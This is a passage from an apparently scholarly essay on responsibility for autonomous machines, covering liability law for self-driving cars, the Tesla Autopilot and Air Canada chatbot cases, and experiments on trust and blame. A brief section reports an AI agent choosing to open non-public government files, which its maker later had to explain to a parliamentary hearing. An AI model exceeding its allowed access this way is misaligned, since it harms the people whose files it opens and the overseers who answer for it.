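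Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Operators are easier to blame if people think of the machine as a competent driver that needs only a supervisor, because any crash then looks like the supervisor's failure.

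The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She had been watching a television show, so she was partly to blame. But the people who decided to delay the emergency braking and to put only one operator in each car faced no charges.

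Companies can use this confusion. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe people who hand a task to a technology and then use the technology to avoid accounting for the results. They call this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, which hides where money came from. One of their examples is Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target people who described themselves as "Jew haters". Nobody at the company had written that category, but the company had built the system that created categories, and it sold advertising with them.

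An employer that uses a program to rank job applicants launders its agency if its only answer to an applicant's complaint is that the program is objective and made the decision. It can use the program without laundering its agency, for example by explaining how it chose the program, what it checked and how an applicant can appeal.

### Statutes and the driver's seat

Lawmakers have had to decide what to do with rules that assume a human driver. In February 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration answered a letter from Google, which was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal equipment standards often mention "the driver", for example when they specify what the driver must be able to see. The agency said that for Google's car it would treat "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" as the driver, which meant the self-driving system.

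Google, which built the car, still had to meet the standards. One of them required a foot-operated brake, and the agency said it could not remove that requirement for a software driver through interpretation. The agency called the software a driver in order to apply rules about equipment, and its letter left open who would pay after a crash.

Traffic law had a similar problem. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but there was nobody in the car to ticket. California had already passed a law that lets police send a notice of non-compliance to the company, starting in July 2026.

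Britain has rewritten its rules more thoroughly. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the car keeps meeting these requirements. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime.

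The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for instance if it runs a red light. She is still responsible for things such as insurance, and she loses this protection if the car properly asks her to take over and she doesn't respond in time. This makes it harder to use her as a moral crumple zone, because the company can't make her answer for the car's driving merely by telling her to stay alert.

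Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. So the victim does not have to find the fault in the software. Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

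The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

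Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This answers Matthias almost directly, because it treats the capacity for unexpected behaviour as part of what the manufacturer sold. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control, so a company that replaces a car's choice rule can't defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

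The directive also helps people who cannot examine the software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and it seems likely that the product was defective or that a defect caused the harm, the court can presume so, and the manufacturer must then prove otherwise. But in most cases the manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could leave some people harmed by a rule the machine learned without compensation, although countries may restrict it.

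### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida has tested how American courts divide responsibility between a driver and the maker of his driver-assistance system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. On a rural road in Key Largo, where Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles an hour, he pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

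The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee told the police that he had looked down. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely but had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

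Angulo and the Benavides estate argued that Autopilot had three defects. Tesla (2025) disputed each of them in a motion after the trial:

| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot outside its operating domain | The manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this one | Restricting the system by location was not industry custom in 2019 |
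| The car did too little to keep drivers attentive | It had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he could get Autopilot back by parking and setting off again | Monitoring drivers by camera was not industry custom, and McGee ignored the warnings he got |
| The car did not brake for the Tahoe | It had detected the Tahoe and the stop sign | No car of the time could brake automatically for an object outside its lane |

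Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. The court rejected this as a reason to avoid a trial, because an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially to it. There was evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had dealt with this danger. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that he might have reached for his phone in any car, but the court said the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out with certainty to go to trial.

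Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. The court thought the question was instead whether people know that relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision is dangerous. That danger was less obvious, given the system's name and what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said about it. Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of people thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

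In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together these make up $42.6 million of about $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

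The same division of fault could have led to a different result if McGee had been the one suing. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Whether a company has to answer for its design therefore depends on who was hurt and where, as well as on the percentages of fault.

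Tesla's strongest argument is about incentives. The company says any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that verdicts like this one will lead manufacturers to leave such features out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that a car made to brake for things outside its lane would more often brake for nothing, and the car behind might then hit it. This is a serious objection to the third alleged defect, because designers have to balance missed obstacles against false alarms.

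It is weaker against the other two. Blocking Autopilot on roads that the manual already ruled out would not have made the car brake for obstacles that weren't there. Tesla's records also showed that McGee repeatedly stopped paying attention, but the company did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system. Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody can foresee what a machine will do. Here the plaintiffs' case was largely about what a driver would do, and Tesla had evidence about that before the crash.

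The jury gave McGee most of the fault but not all of it, so the verdict did not make him a moral crumple zone. The court considered what Tesla had designed and what it had told its customers, and it did not have to decide whether Autopilot was an agent.

The result is not final. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw the verdict out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

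Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may pay much less than the jury awarded. In its motion to the trial court, Tesla argued that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages in this case or, if it does allow them, caps them at three times the compensation Tesla owes. On the jury's figures, that cap would be about $128 million.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A much smaller case dealt more directly with whether a machine can be responsible for its own actions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page of the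 website that stated this policy.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

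The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care and giving inaccurate information to someone who relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check the chatbot's answers against another page. It had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees, and said it would comply. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is more useful for its reasoning than as a precedent.

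Air Canada's argument would have been a clear example of agency laundering if it had worked. The airline chose to let a chatbot answer customers' questions, and benefited when the chatbot answered correctly and cheaply. The airline then tried to make a wrong answer somebody else's responsibility. A customer can't sue a chatbot, so he would have had nobody to recover his money from.

### An agent in government files

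The chatbot could only give Moffatt bad information, but newer agents can act on other people's computers. One of OpenAI's agents chose to open government files that were not public, and in October 2026 the company had to account for this in evidence to an Australian parliamentary hearing.

An agent could produce a statement about what it did and why, and its records might help investigators. But only people at the company can answer to a parliament for letting the agent run with the access it had, or promise that the company will do things differently.

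A parliamentary hearing gives citizens an explanation through their representatives, which is a form of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call public accountability. Unlike a trial, it doesn't decide who is liable. The explanation can be worth having even when nobody has yet shown that a person deserves blame, and the hearing may reveal whether anyone does.

### Whether the law must call a machine an agent

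None of these authorities needed to decide whether a machine was an agent before holding a company responsible. The EU directive bases liability on whether a product was defective, the British Act assigns responsibility to a company in advance, and the Canadian tribunal asked whose website it was. The American road safety agency did call software a driver, but only to make sense of its equipment rules, which shows that a law can describe a machine as doing a person's job without making the machine liable.

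In law, "agent" also has an older meaning: someone who acts on another's behalf. Using an agent in this sense usually adds to a person's responsibility. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Air Canada would normally have been liable. So even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was the airline's agent, the airline should still have been liable.

A more radical proposal is to make some machines legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could one day become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The best argument for the proposal is that if each robot had its own fund or insurance, victims could claim from it without working out which of several companies was at fault.

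But a robot has only the money that someone gives it. A company could put a small sum into each robot's fund and treat that as the limit of what it owed. Fining the robot would not deter it, and might leave its designers with little reason to correct the choice rule. Britain's 2018 law provides the main benefit without these drawbacks, because an insurer pays the victim and then seeks the money back from whoever was at fault.

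The law needs to recognise that machines choose, in the modest sense that a car selects among actions and can select badly even when no part has broken. If courts looked only for broken parts, the family of the cyclist with the trailer would have no case, because the car's sensors and brakes worked. Under the EU directive, they could argue that a car that overtakes a trailer too closely is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In Britain, they could claim from the car's insurer by showing that the car caused the accident while driving itself. Neither claim would require them to prove that the car was an agent.

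## How people trust and blame machines that choose

The jurors in the Tesla trial had to divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. People who ride in a self-driving car, or cycle past one, make rougher judgements about what they can count on and whom they would blame. Economists and psychologists have studied such judgements in experiments, some of which test whether people treat relying on someone's choice differently from relying on chance or a machine.

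### Betrayal and bad luck

In 2004 Bohnet and Zeckhauser compared a trust game with a lottery. In the trust game, one player chose between a sure $10 and letting a stranger decide whether that player got $15 or $8. The lottery offered the same amounts, but a marble drawn from an urn decided between $15 and $8. The 145 participants were all students, mostly American undergraduates.

The researchers asked each participant for the smallest chance of getting $15 at which she would give up the sure $10. The actual chance, which she learned only afterwards, was about 29%, the share of trustees who honoured trust. She took the gamble if her answer was lower than that and got the $10 if it was higher. In theory she had no reason to exaggerate, because exaggerating could not change the actual chance and might make her miss a gamble she would have liked.

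On average, participants wanted a 54% chance when a person decided and a 37% chance when the urn did. But in the trust game the trustee also receives money, so generosity or envy might have affected the answers. In a third version, the urn decided but a second participant received the trustee's share, and the average was 32%.

We can use the formula for the trust threshold to convert this difference into a rough dollar amount. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a threshold of 54% makes sense if the bad outcome, which pays $8, is worth about $4.10 to her. A threshold of 32% makes sense if it is worth about $7.60. So the participants acted roughly as if betrayal by a person cost them $3.50 more than bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this "betrayal aversion".

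Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that a dislike of giving up control to another person, or of having to judge a stranger's character, could also explain their data. They prefer their own explanation because in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who had shirked, which suggests anger at betrayal and not just discomfort with the situation.

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People again generally demanded a higher chance of a good outcome when another person decided. This is a good replication of the result, but it used the same method, which later researchers have questioned.

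But people's answers may depend on what they expect. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* found that people ask for a lower chance of a good outcome when they face worse prospects. If the Boston students expected more from strangers than from an urn, they might have asked for a higher chance with strangers even if they didn't mind betrayal.

Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, addressed this by asking the same 56 students about both a person and a random draw. The students knew that the chance of a good outcome came from the same pool of trustees in both cases. About 45% of them demanded a higher chance from the person, 32% demanded a higher chance from the draw, and the rest treated the two alike. On average, the students demanded a 53.5% chance from the person and 49.4% from the draw. That gap of about 4 percentage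 points is much smaller than the 22 points in the 2004 experiment, and individuals differed greatly.

Another problem is that people often dislike ambiguity, meaning chances they don't know. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, show that attitudes to ambiguity could have produced the 2004 result even if nobody had minded betrayal. In their experiment, some participants bet on which card would come from an unknown deck, others on which snack a partner would choose, and others on how a partner would act in a trust game. Participants disliked the ambiguity of the cards but not of the partner's choice, even when the partner could betray them.

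Li and colleagues found that people responded less to differences in likelihood in the trust game than when betting on a card. They treated an unlikely act of honesty as more likely than it was, and a likely one as less likely. Someone who does this would rather bet on a person than on a card when a good outcome is unlikely, and on a card when it is likely.

How researchers ask the question also matters. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning in which people simply chose whether to trust, after learning what share of trustees were trustworthy. At 46%, about 54% of participants trusted a person, but only 29% took a lottery with the same odds. At 80%, there was no significant difference. People may be reluctant to show a stranger distrust. In this game, refusing to trust also left the stranger with nothing, which may have felt unkind.

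The same review reports a brain-imaging study with the opposite result. Participants trusted human partners in 49% of rounds and a computer that chose at random in 63%, although men accounted for the difference. In the computer rounds, another person still received the trustee's money, so concern for others cannot easily explain why people trusted the computer more.

Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than the one Bohnet and Zeckhauser made in 2004. People often treat a person's choice differently from a lottery with equal odds, but they do not always demand better odds from the person.

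### Safety products that cause harm

A lottery is not much like a tool that people buy for protection. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found in 2003 that people can respond to the failure of a safety product as if it were a betrayal. Aimone and colleagues describe one of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, in which participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious accident, a driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. A driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill her by inflating too hard.

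In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second, one of them because of the airbag. Yet participants tended to avoid the second car, accepting 100 more deaths from other causes to escape one caused by the airbag. Koehler and Gershoff attribute this to people's trust that safety products will protect them, even though a product cannot make promises.

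An airbag cannot betray anyone the way a belayer can, because it doesn't choose how hard to inflate. The participants' reaction is closer to that of Nguyen's climber, who feels betrayed by a rope that has not wronged her. But something other than betrayal may bother them. They may find death by airbag easier to picture, or think it worse to be killed by a device than to die because a device did too little.

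*Safety First?*, a follow-up by Koehler and Gershoff, gives some support to these alternatives. It reports five studies, which used groups of 120 to 246 volunteers, according to Time. People chose the safer product more often if its betrayal was a failure to act, if they saw the risks in pictures, or if they were choosing for someone else. Koehler and Gershoff take this to mean that emotion drives the aversion. But since pictures reduced it, some of it may come from difficulty grasping small percentages.

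Automatic emergency braking carries a similar risk, since a car that brakes for no reason may cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. The airbag studies suggest that buyers might give such crashes more weight than their frequency justifies. A manufacturer who knew this might set the braking threshold too high, letting its cars hit more people to avoid a few alarming false stops. However, participants in the airbag studies chose between described products, and none of the studies tested how buyers respond to braking systems.

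### Robots and computers as partners

A robot can be a partner in a trust game, because it can return money or keep it. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020) compared three almost identical games. In the first, people decided how much to invest in another person. In the second, they invested in a robot programmed to imitate how people play. In the third, they also invested in a robot, but the robot's decision affected how much another person earned.

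People invested about as much in the robots as in other people, but their emotions differed more. Schniter and colleagues found that social emotions, such as guilt or gratitude, depended on whether a person on the other side stood to gain or lose, while other emotions did not. This fits the distinction between reliance and betrayal quite well, because people can hand money to a robot as readily as to a person but react differently when the robot keeps it.

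If participants expected the robots to return money as often as people do, they had little financial reason to treat robots and people differently. Unlike these robots, a self-driving car doesn't copy one person's past choices, so equal investment in the robots does not imply that people would trust a car as much as a human driver.

Wu et al. (2016) used a repeated game in which players entrust coins to each other. People cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates, but came to trust the robots more completely as the game went on. They may have expected a robot that had kept to a pattern to continue, while thinking a person might change their mind. That expectation would be sensible if the machine's choice rule were fixed, but not if it were a car whose company replaced the rule overnight.

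All these games measure whether people trust machines. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people treat machines as well as the machines treat them. In nine experiments, participants played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI agent. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would. But when they expected cooperation, they were more likely to take advantage of the AI than of a person.

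So participants in these experiments trusted the machine and then defected, which is what the original Prisoner's Dilemma rewards. Kuipers's added term t offers one way to describe this. A player who would feel ashamed to cheat a person may feel much less shame about cheating a program, in which case t is smaller for her.

Their later paper, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that American participants took advantage of artificial agents more than of people, while Japanese participants treated the two more alike. The study gives no simple explanation for the difference, and two countries are too few to tell whether culture, experience with robots or something else causes it.

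The finding matters for traffic because a car that always gives way is easy to exploit. Some pedestrians may step out in front of it because they know it will stop, as Millard-Ball predicted. Karpus and colleagues add that people may feel less bad about doing so. A merging driver who would hesitate to cut off another driver might not hesitate to cut off an empty self-driving taxi. But the games used small sums of money and exposed nobody to injury, so they are only weak evidence of how drivers will behave at speed.

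Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and found seemingly inconsistent results across fields. Most participants had never used a language-model agent, and people who talk to one every day may respond differently.

### What a name, a voice or a label does

Designers can make a machine seem more like an agent without changing what it does. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested this in *The mind in the machine* (2014) with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed. A third had the same automated car, but it was named Iris and spoke in a woman's voice.

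Participants said they trusted the car more when it had a name and a voice. In the simulation, another driver caused a crash, and people with the humanlike car reacted more calmly to it. They also blamed the car less than did people whose automated car lacked these features.

The experiment is useful because it measured heart rates and visible reactions as well as what people said. But a short session in a simulator cannot show whether the effect lasts over months of commuting, and the experiment took place before most people had talked to a capable machine. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports that later studies also found that humanlike features can increase trust in automated cars. Those studies used different designs, so they support the general idea but do not exactly replicate the experiment.

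Dorsch and Deroy tested whether calling a system "trustworthy" affects people differently from calling it "reliable", which bears on Ryan's proposal to replace the first word with the second. They recruited participants online in June 2024 and analysed answers from 478 of them. Each participant read a text defining either trustworthy AI or reliable AI, then three short stories about AI that helped a driver to plan a route, park or steer. Apart from the label, the stories were the same for both groups.

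The researchers had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people who read about "trustworthy" AI would hold it less accountable and blame it less. Neither happened:

| Question, on a scale of 1 to 5 | "Trustworthy" group | "Reliable" group |
|---|---|---|
| How accountable is the AI? | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| How blameworthy is it? | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| How confident would you be driving with it? | 3.42 | 3.50 |
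| How confident would you be learning to drive with it? | 3.52 | 3.59 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the study was large enough for that to be informative. For blame, the 95% confidence interval excludes differences larger than about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

Participants then answered eight general questions about automotive AI. The groups differed on two of them, with the "trustworthy" group agreeing more that such AI would be easy to learn to use and that it "cares about our well-being". Even if the label had no effect, eight independent questions would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant difference. After a common correction for asking eight questions, the result about caring (p = 0.003) would remain significant, but the result about ease of use (p = 0.048) would not.

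Even that result may come from the definition participants read and not from the word "trustworthy". Dorsch and Deroy point out that participants read in the definition that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. People who had just read this could easily agree that the AI cares about them.

The null results are some evidence against Ryan's worry that talk of trust diverts responsibility, because the label made no measurable difference to how much people blamed the AI. But the stories were about driver assistance, and participants rated only the AI, not the company behind it. A company might still escape some blame by calling its car trustworthy, and this experiment would not have detected that. Overall acceptance of the technology did not differ between the labels either, so a company would apparently lose little by switching to "reliable".

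### Experience and warnings

Labels may matter less than what people see a machine do. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they chose between an exciting trip without a phone connection and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked well until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. If a participant chose the exciting trip on those days, the cat died.

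As the robot succeeded day after day, people trusted it more and checked it less. Some participants had also seen a demonstration of the robot's skills or read reports from other users, but this had little effect or wore off. Their own good experience mattered most. A year of uneventful rides will probably influence a passenger much more than a published safety case, although the safety case may be more informative about the latest software.

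These participants may not have trusted the robot too much. Checking less often is reasonable after three weeks of success, and the researchers had decided when the robot would fail. The experiment shows how quickly people stop checking, but we would need to know the robot's real failure rate to say that they stopped too soon.

Imagined situations can also mislead. Ullrich and colleagues describe a study by Paul Robinette and others in which a robot guided people out of a building during a staged fire, with smoke and an alarm. People followed the robot even if they had just watched it fail. In the same team's earlier computer simulations, people had not followed a faulty robot. If behaviour can reverse between a simulation and a staged emergency, readers should be cautious about studies that ask people what they would do in a car.

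### Dividing blame between a driver and a car

Many experiments on blame also use imagined cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and another could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants said how much blame each driver deserved.

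When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national rules might be a better way to set safety standards.

The verdict in *Benavides* was similar in that it put most of the fault on the driver. But one verdict cannot confirm the experiment, and the jurors divided fault between a driver and a company, not a driver and a piece of software. They also awarded punitive damages, which do not suggest a weak reaction.

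In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent a crash. This is experimental evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone. It also suggests that explaining the limits of human attention may not be enough to change whom people blame.

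People can hold a machine responsible without regarding it as a person. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy compared two systems that warn drivers of danger, one of which used AI. Participants considered both to be mere tools, but they gave only the AI system a share of the responsibility for what happened. They may have assumed that an intelligent warning system ought to know better, or they may have been using the AI as a stand-in for its designers, and ratings on a scale cannot distinguish these explanations.

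In three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a human-like mind in an AI blamed it more for wrongdoing. Joo also examined whether the company then received less blame, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

The first of these results does not imply the second, because people can blame one party more without blaming another less. If we learn that a bank robber planned the robbery carefully, we can blame him more without blaming his accomplice any less. To show that making a machine humanlike reduces blame for its maker, an experiment has to measure blame for the maker separately.

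Seeing a mind in a machine may reduce blame when the machine seems careful but unlucky, and increase it when the machine seems to have done wrong. This would explain why Joo's finding seems to contradict that of Waytz and colleagues, whose participants blamed the car less when it had a name and a voice. In their simulator, another driver caused the crash, so people who thought their car competent had a reason to excuse it. In Joo's cases, the AI had done something wrong.

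### Why behaviour does not settle how people should trust

In a driving simulator, two automated cars drove identically, but people trusted one more because it had a name and a voice. Since the cars were equally safe, the same level of trust was right for both. The experiment shows that the name and voice raised people's trust, but it cannot show whether they brought that trust closer to the right level. Judging that would require knowing how well the cars drove.

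Betrayal aversion is harder to assess, because part of what people want to avoid is a feeling. If being betrayed hurts more than being unlucky, someone who demands better odds when relying on a person than on chance may be accounting for a real harm. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, a 2005 reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Koehler and Gershoff argue that the aversion is not a mistake. Their defence is fairly convincing when a few dollars are at stake, but less so for the airbag, where avoiding one death caused by the airbag itself would mean 100 other deaths.

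Aversion to betrayal can also be useful because people respond to it. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* found that trustees honoured trust more often when the people trusting them might mind being betrayed. This made trusting more profitable on average, even though the aversion also made people warier. An airbag or a car with a fixed choice rule cannot respond to a buyer's feelings, but the company that makes it can, if it knows that customers will be angrier about a death its product causes than about one it fails to prevent.

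That might lead the company to test its airbags more carefully, which would be good, or to sell a weaker airbag that never kills anyone but saves fewer people. Experiments can help predict which of these responses customers will reward, but the company still has to decide how many deaths caused by airbags it should accept to prevent deaths in crashes.
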